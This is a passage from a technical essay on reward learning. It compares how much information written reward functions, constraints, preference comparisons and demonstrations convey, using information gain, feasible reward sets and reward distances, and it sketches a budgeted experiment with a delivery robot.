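The last row treats a reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definitive statement of it. Ratner and colleagues' method for combining separately designed rewards relies on the same idea. Jeon and colleagues do not list cost thresholds, but their approach seems to extend to them. The options would be all the thresholds a designer might have set, and each would represent the behaviour of an agent trained under it.

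Under this rule, a long message can carry little information. Suppose there are eight candidate reward functions, and six of them, including the one the designer wrote, send a robot along the same path in the test room. Naming one of eight takes 3 bits. But a designer who had any of the six in mind could have written any other and seen the same path, so the robot can rule out only the two candidates outside that group. That reduces its uncertainty by $\log_2(8/6)$, or about 0.4 bits.

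Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping a suitable distance from a person and a table. They consider 1,371 possible sets of weights, so naming one takes 10.4 bits. The designer writes a reward function that works in two training environments. Many other weights would have worked there too, but some of them take the arm too close to the person in two new environments. After the designer improves one of the robot's paths and answers one comparison, all the remaining weights produce the right path in all four environments. Jeon and colleagues constructed this case to show how the method works, so it doesn't indicate how often a single comparison would be enough.

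### Choosing between demonstrations and comparisons

A robot can use the same formula to calculate the information gain of different kinds of feedback and ask for the most informative one. Jeon and colleagues tested this on eight simulated grids of 25 by 25 squares, four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on the amounts of red, green and blue in each square, and the program had to work out the three weights. It could ask for demonstrations only, comparisons only, or whichever looked better at the time. Each run had ten rounds of questions, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 different true rewards.

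The program learned a great deal from the first demonstrations and almost nothing from later ones. It learned more slowly from comparisons, but they eventually narrowed the possibilities further. When it could use both, it requested demonstrations early and comparisons later. It reached lower regret than with demonstrations alone, and in fewer rounds than with comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues had already chosen this order by hand for their Atari agents.

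In their experiment, Jeon and colleagues did not quite follow the information-gain formula. They assumed error-free answers and chose the question that would leave the fewest candidate rewards. For demonstrations they used the average number left, and for comparisons the worst case, which puts comparisons at a slight disadvantage unless a pair splits the candidates evenly. More importantly, they counted a demonstration and a comparison as one round each. They note that a researcher could account for human time, but they did not do so.

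Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, dropped the assumption of error-free answers and found that the advantage of demonstrations depends on how reliable people are. They simulated people with different levels of reliability ($\beta$) on small coloured grids and calculated the maximum expected information from a demonstration, a comparison or an emergency stop. Demonstrations carried the most information when people chose very reliably, but comparisons carried more than demonstrations when people made many mistakes, even though $\beta$ was the same for both.

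This is surprising, because a demonstration is a choice among far more options. Ghosal and colleagues explain it with a simplified example in which a person cares about one feature of the task, and the robot knows neither which feature it is nor whether the person likes it. A few of the possible demonstrations reveal the preference clearly, but many more reveal it weakly, so a careless person will often choose a weak one. A comparison can be limited to two options that both reveal the preference clearly, so even a careless person chooses between informative options. But the robot may ask about the wrong feature. Comparisons always do better when the task has only one feature. When it has many, most comparisons ask about the wrong one, and demonstrations do better unless people are very unreliable.

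Measuring information with simulated people who never make mistakes may therefore produce a different ranking of the channels than measuring it with real people. Error rates can also differ between channels. Ghosal and colleagues tested seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The experimenters deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls, and people did much worse at them than at comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. Estimating $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback, instead of setting it to 1, helped most when the program also chose what to ask for. The result depends on those controls, and with an easier interface the demonstrations might have been as reliable as the comparisons.

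### Bits per hour

Dividing information by time seems to give a fair common measure. Ibarz and colleagues call comparisons inefficient because they provide "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". They give no calculation, but the 2017 experiments allow a rough check. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, which is 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. If 10% of the answers were wrong, they would provide at most about 380 to 640 bits an hour, and less if the answers were predictable, so the estimate is plausible.

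Written rewards do not clearly beat that rate. OpenAI spent two hours on the backflip function, which works out to 800 bits an hour for the function as printed, or about 250 for the shortened version. Both figures are based on message length, so they may overstate how much information the function contains about the intended flip. A designer who stated the arena's three thresholds in ten seconds would be sending about 7,200 bits an hour, but that rate means little because it leaves out the work on the detectors.

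Combining demonstrations with comparisons may use human time better than comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues report that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons outperformed agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. At four seconds each, the 5,700 fewer comparisons would save a person more than six hours. However, a simulated labeller supplied most of the labels in these experiments.

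Not all of that saving comes from information about the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, comparisons alone produced no progress. A demonstration shows the agent how to reach the interesting parts of the game as well as what to aim for. In Enduro, where the demonstrator played relatively poorly, adding demonstrations made the agents worse. An experiment that measures only the final score cannot separate what the agent learned about the goal from what it learned about how to play.

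### The choice of prior

Information gain depends on the prior, the probabilities the robot gives to each candidate reward before any feedback arrives. The 20 bits for the arena's thresholds assume that every percentage is equally likely. If the only possible values were 90, 95 and 99%, all equally likely, the same three thresholds would carry only 4.8 bits. The prior also limits the total information that feedback can provide. Ghosal and colleagues used 1,000 candidate rewards, so no amount of feedback could provide more than about 10 bits. All of those candidates already assumed that only the colours of the squares matter.

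Whether labels work at all can depend on the learner's assumptions. In *Preference Transformer*, an agent learned a double backflip only when its reward model took earlier moments into account. An agent whose reward model scored each moment separately failed, and no number of labels would have fixed that, because such a model has no record of how many rotations the agent has completed.

The usual way to handle dependence on the prior is to give every channel the same prior and repeat the calculation with several others. If the same channel comes out ahead each time, the choice of prior does not explain its lead. Feedback also tends to outweigh the prior as it accumulates, provided the prior did not rule out the true reward. This method works well for comparing two ways of choosing questions, but less well for comparing channels, because the shared candidate rewards usually differ only in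 their weights on features that somebody has already defined. The comparison then leaves out learning the features from labels, which may be most of what labels are for in a real project.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a reward function also depends on the programming language and its libraries. If a library already contained a backflip function, a designer could specify the task by typing its name. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, partly solves this problem. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes that length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a program that translates between them. That difference hardly matters for very long programs. But a translator is far longer than a six-line reward function, so this limit gives no useful guarantee for the backflip.

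A more practical solution is to fix the language and library before the test, give them to every participant and publish them with the results. This makes the lengths of two reward functions comparable, but gives no common scale for code and labels. Jeon and colleagues' approach avoids the problem by comparing what reward functions make the robot do. Two functions that produce the same behaviour in testing then carry the same information, whatever their length. But someone has to decide which functions the designer might have written. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may be wrong about this unseen set of options and so draw worse conclusions about the reward.

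### The assumed model of human choice

All of these calculations need a formula for how people choose, and people may not follow it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and in the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because only the scrape is penalised, but most people would probably prefer the second. A program that assumes people compare totals may treat that preference as a mistake, or conclude that scraping the wall is good.

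Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. On a grid task, this model predicted people's answers better than a model in which people compare the clips' total reward, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. They also prove that if people did compare totals, even infinitely many answers would not always be enough to identify the goal. Both clips in a pair usually have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step would change no answer, but it can make an agent that hurries to the finish put off finishing to collect more reward. If people judge by the quality of the actions, infinitely many answers are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

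A wrong value of $\beta$ can do serious damage even when the formula is right. Suppose a person picks the worse of two clips that differ by one point of true reward. With $\beta=1$, the program assigns such mistakes a probability of 27%, so this one changes its estimate of the reward only a little. With $\beta=10$, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. The calculated uncertainty would then fall sharply while the program settled on the wrong goal. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing too low when the true value is unknown. But underestimating how reliable people are at comparisons may lead the program to request less informative feedback instead.

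Their main remedy is calibration. The researcher gives people a reward function to follow when giving feedback, and the program estimates how often their feedback departs from it. In simulations with people who were both short-sighted and overly influenced by extreme moments, this cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a program given the exact biases. The margins of error were around 0.1, so these differences are somewhat uncertain. Calibration did not help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen next, because no value of $\beta$ reproduced their choices well. Calibration also takes human time, which belongs in the label budget, and it assumes that people can judge as consistently by a goal they have just been given as by their own.

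A researcher can also set aside some of the answers and check how well each model of choice predicts them. This would expose a model that fits people badly, but two models that predict equally well may still give different bit counts. If the channels rank differently under the two models, the researcher can't tell from the bit counts which channel conveyed more.

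## Measuring which reward functions the feedback rules out

A bit count describes the feedback itself. A researcher can instead measure the size of the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the feedback so far. The more a person has conveyed about the goal, the smaller this set should be, whatever form the feedback took.

### How comparisons cut a circle of weights

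Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends on two features of its route $\xi$, the number of parcels it delivers and the metres it drives on grass. If $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the two amounts and $w$ the two weights, the total reward is

$$R(\xi)=w\cdot\Phi(\xi)=w_1\times\text{parcels}+w_2\times\text{metres of grass}$$

The robot doesn't know the weights, or even whether its owner minds the grass. Doubling both weights changes no preference between routes, so only their direction matters, and each possible goal is a point on a circle. If the owner prefers route A to route B, the weights must satisfy

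$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)\big)\ge 0$$

This inequality cuts the circle along a line through its centre and keeps one half. Further answers cut what is left:

| How the preferred route differs from the other | What the answer implies | Share of the circle left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 more parcels, same grass | $w_1\ge 0$ | 1/2 |
| Same parcels, 5 fewer metres of grass | $w_2\le 0$ | 1/4 |
| 1 more parcel, 1 more metre of grass | $w_1\ge -w_2$ | 1/8 |
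| 3 more parcels, 1 more metre of grass | nothing new | 1/8 |

The last question was wasted. If one parcel is worth a metre of grass, three parcels must be too.

When all directions start out equally likely and the answers contain no errors, the size of the set converts directly into bits. Every direction still in the set remains equally likely, so the uncertainty falls by

$$\log_2\frac{\text{share before}}{\text{share after}}$$

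An answer that halves the set provides $\log_2 2$, or one bit. The first three answers therefore provide three bits in total and the fourth provides none, which matches the information gain for the same questions.

The match no longer holds when people make mistakes. A wrong answer rules out the half that contains the true weights, and later answers cannot restore them. If 10% of answers are wrong, there is a 41% chance of at least one mistake in five answers and an 88% chance in twenty. A learner that allows for errors assigns some weights a lower probability without ruling them out, so the feasible set has no sharp boundary to measure.

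### What unlimited data cannot settle

A feasible set can stop shrinking while it still contains many reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions each source of data would fail to distinguish, even with unlimited data. It treats a source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the two reward functions produce the same data, so no amount of it can distinguish them.

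One way to build such a pair is potential shaping. Give every state $s$ a number $h(s)$, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent earns a bonus for reaching a state with a high number and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole attempt, the total changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state. The best policy stays the same, so demonstrations cannot reveal whether the person's own reward includes such bonuses.

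Skalse and colleagues use this remaining ambiguity to rank sources. Source $f$ is at least as informative as source $g$ if $f$ separates every pair of reward functions that $g$ separates. For example, exact scores for whole attempts are at least as informative as error-free comparisons of those attempts, because anyone who has the scores can work out the comparisons. The order is only partial, since two sources may each separate reward functions that the other cannot. Combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either does alone.

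For example, suppose an agent can take an outcome worth 1 point, or gamble on an even chance of outcomes worth 3 and 0. The gamble averages 1.5 points, so the agent should take it. If the best outcome were worth 1.5 instead of 3, the gamble would average 0.75, and the agent should refuse it. A person who never makes mistakes ranks the three outcomes in the same order either way, so the agent cannot learn whether to gamble from comparisons of single outcomes. It can learn this from a demonstration, which shows whether the person gambles, or by asking the person to choose between the certain outcome and the gamble.

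Labelling mistakes can help rule out reward functions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose an outcome with reward 3 over one with reward 1 about 88% of the time, but would choose reward 1.5 over reward 1 only about 62% of the time. The error rate therefore shows how far apart the rewards are, which perfect answers do not. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of the errors, so it does not justify preferring careless labellers.

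The leftover ambiguity matters only if it changes the behaviour the person wants. If all the remaining reward functions have the same best policies, the agent can use any of them. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most common sources of feedback narrow the set enough for this, including demonstrations and comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors. The main exception is error-free comparisons in environments where chance plays a part. They leave the analysis of small amounts of data to future work.

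### Five queries of each kind

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured the feasible set under small budgets. Their agent moved on a small grid of white and grey cells, and the reward had one weight for each colour. They represented all possible weights as a disk and defined the volume of the feasible set as the share of the disk that satisfied every inequality so far. They estimated this share by checking a dense grid of points on the disk. The feedback came from a program that knew the true weights and answered randomly chosen queries without mistakes. The researchers averaged the volume over 100 random draws of queries.

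They gave four kinds of feedback the same budget of five queries, then worked out the set that unlimited feedback of each kind would leave:

| Feedback | What a person would do | Inequalities per query | Rank with five queries | Rank with unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Show a best path | many | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison | Choose the better of any two paths | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Correction | Improve a path from the same start | 1 | 3 | 2 |
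| Emergency stop | Halt the agent partway along a path | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Rank 1 means the smallest set of reward functions left. Demonstrations lead at first because each one implies many preferences: at every cell on the path, the demonstrated move must be at least as good as each alternative. A path through four cells with four possible moves in each can give 12 inequalities, so five demonstrations might give 60, while five comparisons give five. Emergency stops do worst because each one compares a path only with a halted version of itself, and repeated stops tend to rule out many of the same reward functions.

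Equal numbers of queries therefore give very different amounts of information. On this grid, a single demonstration left only a thin wedge of weights, which further demonstrations barely narrowed. It took 15 to 20 comparisons to get close to that. At four seconds each, those would take 60 to 80 seconds, so a demonstration would save time only if it took less than that. *MAVRL* (2026), which presents another method for learning from several kinds of feedback, describes its budgets as identical across kinds. However, in its grid worlds it used 64 comparisons, one demonstration and 256 stops, in effect assuming that these amounts are equivalent without measuring whether they are.

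With unlimited queries, comparisons rule out more reward functions than the other kinds of feedback because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones. Demonstrations show only that the best path beats the others. Each inequality from a demonstration, correction or stop is also a comparison between two paths, so the full set of comparisons includes them all and leaves no more possible reward functions than the others do. To prove that it leaves strictly fewer, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one comparison adds information that the other kind of feedback doesn't imply.

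The proof also assumes that a demonstrated path is better than every alternative from the same start. This is true in the paper's grids, where each move has a fixed result. In the gamble, a sensible choice can lead to the worst outcome, and a demonstration rules out reward functions that comparisons of outcomes can't. So even with unlimited data, comparisons don't always rule out more than demonstrations when results depend on chance.

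### Whether comparisons overtook demonstrations

In the paper's appendix, Larian and colleagues repeat the test on the same grid with budgets from 1 to 20 queries. They say their heatmaps of the surviving weights show comparisons overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows. But in their volume curves, demonstrations stay ahead at every budget, and comparisons only come close from about 15 queries.

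These accounts cannot both be right about how much volume remains. The shade at each point of a heatmap gives the share of 100 random draws in which those weights survived. Averaging these shares over the disk gives the average volume, which the curves plot. If comparisons had overtaken demonstrations in the heatmaps, the curves would also have crossed, barring small differences between random draws.

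The curves are a better guide than the heatmaps because they turn each map into a number, and the crossover is described as "only partial" in the text beside the heatmaps. Comparisons nearly caught up within 20 queries but did not get ahead. They should get ahead at some larger budget, since their final set on this grid is smaller, but the tests don't show how large. Someone planning a study with 50 or 500 labels can't tell from these results whether comparisons would be ahead by then.

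### When more feedback in one environment does not help

The environment also limits what feedback can reveal. Suppose a household robot trains in a room where every vase stands on carpet and there is no other carpet. Each step near a vase is then also a step on carpet, so feedback can reveal only the sum of the two reward weights. If the true weights are −2 for vases and 0 for carpet, the person would give the same answers as if they were +3 and −5. In a room where vases stand on tiles, a robot with the second pair of weights would seek out the vases.

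Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider every direction that can be built by adding and scaling the feature differences between paths in one environment. In the first room, there is only one direction, in which vases and carpet change together. If a second environment adds a new direction, some wrong reward function fits all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second. The proof constructs such a function by changing the true weights in a way that affects no comparison in the first environment but is large enough to reverse a preference in the second. The theorem does not apply when the second environment adds no new direction.

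To see how common such ambiguity is, the researchers used optimal demonstrations to compute feasible sets for 200 random layouts of a two-by-three grid. Some layouts left a thin wedge of weights, while others, usually those with more grey cells, left a much larger set. The researchers present this as confirmation that the theorem describes typical cases, but by their own analysis, adding comparisons in the same layout could shrink many of these sets further. The results show that how much demonstrations narrow the weights depends on the environment, but they don't show that the remaining ambiguity would persist under every kind of feedback.

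Skalse and colleagues prove a more severe limit for feedback that depends only on an action's average reward, as a demonstrator's choices may. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 2 give the same average as rewards of 5 and −3, so the demonstrator would act the same way under both. In a new environment where the first outcome happens 90% of the time, the averages become 0.2 and 4.2. If the outcome probabilities change for enough actions, the learned reward can be almost anything in the new environment. Comparisons avoid this problem if people see clips of the separate outcomes. The problem also disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on what happens next.

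Using several environments is the obvious remedy. Larian and colleagues wrote a program that first picks the environments that add the most new inequalities, then picks queries within them. They tested it on 50 grid worlds and 50 worlds with lava, holding back ten of each for testing. The rewards learned from its queries led to zero regret in the unseen grid worlds and nearly zero in the unseen lava worlds, while the same number of random queries in random environments left more regret. The program also used fewer environments, about five instead of six for demonstrations and nine instead of eleven for stops. The benefit therefore came from better choices of environments and queries, though the test doesn't separate their effects. The program also knew the true reward when it made these choices, which a robot still learning the reward would not.

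### How far the measure reaches the three channels

Preference labels fit this approach best, since each comparison makes one cut in the set of possible reward functions. But the calculations above need a short list of features. A reward model that works from video has no such list, and it has thousands or millions of weights, so a program can't check their possible values point by point.

The measure can give an absurd result for a written reward function. Taken literally, the function leaves exactly one candidate, a single point on the circle, so by volume it would score better than any number of labels, however wrong it was. More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty study submitted a function that failed to specify the task, and each of those functions would have received a perfect score. The size of the remaining set is therefore informative only if the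 set still contains the true reward.

It is fairer to use Jeon and colleagues' rule, which treats the written reward function as evidence about the designer's goal. The set of feasible reward functions can then be large, and a researcher can compare its volume with the volume that preference labels leave. The result still depends on which other functions the designer might have written.

Constraints are harder to include because a constraint rules out some policies without ranking the rest. Suppose the delivery robot may drive at most 5 metres on grass on average. This excludes a policy that averages 6 metres but doesn't rank a policy that averages 1 above one that averages 4. No fixed pair of weights on parcels and grass has the same effect everywhere, because enough extra parcels would always justify a sixth metre. A Lagrange multiplier may provide a penalty that keeps the robot within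 the limit in one neighbourhood, but the penalty would have to be higher in a neighbourhood where shortcuts across the grass save more time.

A researcher could calculate the share of policies that a constraint excludes, but no fixed rate converts this into a share of reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists environments with constraints among the cases its theory doesn't cover. The volume measure can therefore compare labels with demonstrations, corrections and stops, and, under extra assumptions, with written rewards, but it cannot yet put a cost threshold on the same scale.

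### Why a small set can still mean high regret

A set of reward functions can have a small volume and still allow a wide range of values for one weight. Suppose a task has four features, one of which is contact with lava, and each weight can lie anywhere in a fixed range. Feedback that narrows three weights to a hundredth of their ranges but gives no information about lava leaves a millionth of the original volume. Feedback that narrows all four weights to a tenth of their ranges leaves a ten-thousandth, 100 times as much, but the robot can learn to avoid lava only from this second kind of feedback.

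Larian and colleagues' lava worlds had four features, with a weight of −8 for lava and −0.05 for each step. When the queries were random, emergency stops led to lower regret than comparisons, although stops had left the largest sets of possible reward functions on the two-colour grid. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched. A ranking by volume on one task can therefore fail to predict the ranking by regret on another. The researchers report no volumes for the lava worlds, so the results don't show whether the larger set did better there.

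Two studies of how robots should choose their questions suggest that a robot can behave well without learning the reward weights precisely. In a simulated driving task, *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) compared questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights with questions chosen to avoid costly mistakes. After ten questions, the first method came closer to the true weights, but both produced equally good behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) that learning every weight wastes questions, because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. Their robot draws pairs of plausible reward functions and picks the question whose answer should make such pairs agree most about behaviour. They measure agreement in several ways, such as whether two functions rank the same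 routes alike.

Ellis and colleagues tested this where the robot learned in one setting and had to act in another. In one test, it learned where a patient wanted a spoon held by using clips of one model of robot arm, then had to apply that to a different arm. Its learned rewards matched the true ones better than rewards learned from questions that maximised information gain, by up to 85%. However, they scored the rewards with the same kinds of measure that their method optimises, and simulated all the answers. They didn't measure the regret of robots trained on the learned rewards.

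A researcher who knows the true reward, as in most simulated benchmarks, can skip the feasible set and measure how far a learned or written reward is from the true one. Subtracting the weights is a poor way to do this. Multiplying a reward function by 100 moves it far away without changing which policies it favours, while a very small reward and its exact opposite are close together but favour opposite policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this in three steps:

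1. They remove differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping.
2. They scale both reward functions to the same size.
3. They measure the distance between the results.

With a common choice of distance, halving the result gives a value from 0 to 1. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a value near 0 means that two reward functions rank policies in almost the same order, and a value near 1 means that they rank them in almost the opposite order.

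Unlike volume, this distance comes with a guarantee about regret. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward $R_1$ under policy $\pi$. If the other reward function, $R_2$, rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

The left side is the loss from choosing according to $R_2$, $d$ is the distance, and $U$ is a constant for the environment. A small enough distance therefore rules out a large loss. A matching lower bound also holds, so a large distance means that some choice made according to $R_2$ would cause a large loss.

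The guarantee is for the worst case, so Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also checked typical cases with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. Their distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier distances. They also tested it on the Reacher arm task, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. A version of the true reward with potential shaping should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on the unhalved scale from 0 to 2. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order was right, so such estimates can show whether a hand-written function or a reward model fitted to labels is closer to the true reward, but not whether either is close enough to be safe.

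## Running a fair comparison on a single task

Constraints don't fit naturally into a feasible reward set, but reward functions, constraints and preference labels can each be used to train an agent. A comparison of all three therefore has to be based on how the agents behave and how much human effort each one required.

There seems to be no published study in which people specified the same task through a reward function, a constraint and preference labels, with equal effort on each. The backflip experiment covered two of these channels, with a single result for each. But the parts of a fuller test exist in a series of Minecraft competitions and in research on classifying images and text. Such a test could use the delivery robot's task, which is to deliver parcels in a neighbourhood and keep off the lawns.

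### A measure of success that no channel can read

The researcher first decides how to score the finished agents. Everyone who specifies the task gets the same written description of it, whichever channel they use, but doesn't see the scoring method. With access to it, a designer would copy it into the reward function, someone setting a constraint threshold could try values until the score peaked, and a simulated labeller could use it for every answer.

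*NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) set four tasks for the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition, all in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in an open world. An agent had to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen two animals beside a village house, or build a house in the village's style. The software gave no reward for any of these. Teams received a description of each task and 40 to 80 recordings of humans attempting it, according to *Problem Statements*, a page on AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest.

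Judges who had read the same descriptions watched videos of two agents and chose the better one. Participants could not act as judges in the final round. A rating system called TrueSkill turned the choices into scores. It estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate, and updates both after every comparison.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that scores of this kind are meaningful only relative to the group of agents in the matches. A researcher who judges the four-hour agents in January and the 32-hour agents in March can't plot both on one graph unless both sets of matches include the same reference agents. Milani et al. (2023) later published over 3,000 comparisons of human players and programs on the BASALT tasks in *BEDD*, which serve as a fixed leaderboard for new agents.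 For the delivery robot, judges could instead accept or reject each delivery round, in neighbourhoods that nobody saw while specifying the task. The share of accepted rounds in January could then be compared directly with the share in March.

Judging also takes many comparisons, because agents often look equally good or equally bad. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that judges called a draw 80% of the time in 2021 and between 27% and 44% of the time in 2022, depending on the task. The 2022 judges were Mechanical Turk workers instead of contractors, and they now had to justify their answers, so better agents may explain only part of the drop.

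The test also needs an agent trained without any feedback. In many standard benchmarks, such an agent does surprisingly well. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hopper received the same positive reward at every step. It reached about a third of an expert's score, because a robot rewarded at every step learns not to fall over, and Hopper's official score also depends on staying upright. If the delivery robot passes 10% of rounds without feedback, no channel should get credit for the first 10%.

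### Human costs, with computing recorded separately

Each channel has some costs that come before the first draft or label and others that grow with use. If $F$ is the fixed cost in hours, $c$ the hours for each further unit and $n$ the number of units, the total effort is

$$E=F+c\,n$$

The figures below are invented, like all the results for the delivery robot in this section:

| Channel | Fixed work | Hours | Each further unit | Time per unit |
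|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Learn what the simulator can measure | 2 | Write a draft and watch its agent | 1 hour |
| Constraint | Write a simple reward for parcels and a detector for grass | 3 | Revise the threshold or detector and watch the agent | 1 hour |
| Preference labels | Write a guide, set up the interface and practise | 4 | Compare two clips | 12 seconds |

Sixteen hours would be enough for 14 drafts of a reward function, 13 versions of a constraint or 3,600 comparisons. The hours counted for the constraint have to include any preliminary work to find a workable threshold. If a program supplies the labels, the hours spent on its reward function count too.

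Computing should be reported separately from human effort. The 14 drafts require 14 training runs, while the 3,600 comparisons could all go into one long run. Giving each channel the same total computing would leave each draft with a fourteenth of the training, and converting machine hours into human hours would require a price that changes every year. Giving every run the same maximum length and reporting how many runs each channel used is more useful. BASALT also counted computing separately from human time, so a program that had to wait a few hours for a person's answer lost no computing time.

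### Several budgets for each channel

A test at one level of effort can't show whether a channel is better in general or only at that level. The researcher therefore repeats the test at several levels, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. Each level doubles the last because improvements usually slow down as effort grows, so going from 4 to 8 hours is likely to matter more than going from 28 to 32.

A researcher can assign different people to each budget of 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, or have the same people work for 32 hours and save their progress at 4, 8 and 16. With five people per group in each of the three channels, separate groups would take 900 hours of work, and saving progress would take 480. But someone who knows they have 32 hours may spend the first four building tools, so their saved progress would understate what they could do with only four hours. Preference labels have a similar problem,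 because a system with 32 hours of labels spreads them over the whole of training, and its agent is still unfinished at the four-hour mark. Separate groups are better if the researcher has the resources for them.

The researcher should give everyone the same introduction to the robot and simulator, then assign them to channels at random. Results varied so much between the experts in Booth and colleagues' study that the researcher also needs several people at each point and several training runs for each specification.

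### A worked example in which the curves cross

Suppose the delivery test produces these results, as average shares of accepted rounds:

| Human hours | Reward function | Constraint | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 8 | 55% | 60% | 40% |
| 16 | 64% | 70% | 63% |
| 32 | 68% | 72% | 79% |

At four hours the labels have not improved the robot's behaviour, because the set-up has used all the time. The reward function is best at first, since even a rough draft that rewards deliveries teaches the robot something. The constraint overtakes it once the grass detector works, but then levels off, perhaps because residents object to things that nobody wrote a detector for, such as driving through flower beds. The labels can teach the robot to avoid flower beds, but only after thousands of comparisons.

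If we draw straight lines between the points, the reward function leads up to 7 hours, the constraint from 7 to 24 hours, and the labels after that. Three researchers who each tested only one budget, at 4, 16 and 32 hours, would therefore name three different winners, and each would be right about the budget they tested.

Reading across the graph instead of up gives the exchange rates. For a chosen level of quality, the researcher finds how many hours each channel needs to reach it:

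| Accepted rounds | Reward function | Constraint | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0 hours | 5.7 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 60% | 12.4 hours | 8.0 hours | 15.0 hours |
| 70% | not reached | 16.0 hours | 23.0 hours |
| 75% | not reached | not reached | 28.0 hours |

At 60%, an hour of work on the constraint is worth about 1.9 hours of labelling work, set-up included, and at 70% it is worth about 1.4 hours. No ratio can be calculated at 75%, because no tested amount of work on the constraint reached that quality. A statement such as "a constraint is worth 3,000 labels" therefore needs to specify the level of quality.

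The exchange rates also depend on small differences in the scores. Between 16 and 32 hours the constraint improves by only two points, so an error of one point changes the number of hours by eight. Errors of that size are likely. If judges watch 100 rounds from each 16-hour agent, the difference between 70% and 63% has a standard error of 6.7 points, almost as large as the difference. They would have to watch about 360 rounds from each agent to make the difference twice its standard error, even without counting the variation between designers. A report should give a range for each exchange rate and for each point where the curves cross.

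### How many examples a prompt is worth

Research on language models offers a way to summarise a pair of curves in one number. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) compared two ways of training a language model to classify text. In the first, the model learned the categories only from labelled examples, through an extra layer added to it. The second also used labelled examples, but a prompt written by a person turned each text into a question, which the model answered by filling in a word such as "yes" or "no". A prompt is a short written instruction, so the test resembles a comparison between a written reward function and labels.

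They trained both versions on increasing numbers of examples, from 10 up to the full dataset, and repeated each run four times. Then they found the range of accuracy that both versions reached, and measured how many more examples the version without a prompt needed at each level in that range. The average of these differences is the prompt's value. The same calculation works for hours. If $E_A(q)$ and $E_B(q)$ are the hours that channels A and B need to reach quality $q$, and both reach every level from $q_1$ to $q_2$, then A saves on average

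$$\frac{1}{q_2-q_1}\int_{q_1}^{q_2}\big(E_B(q)-E_A(q)\big)\,dq$$

The value of a prompt varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Value of the prompt, in labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 3,506 ± 536 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 752 ± 46 |
| Choosing a likely cause or effect (COPA) | 288 ± 242 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | −424 ± 74 |

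The prompt hurt performance on WiC, and the estimate for COPA is so uncertain that the prompt may have been worth very little there. An exchange rate measured on one task therefore can't be relied on for another.

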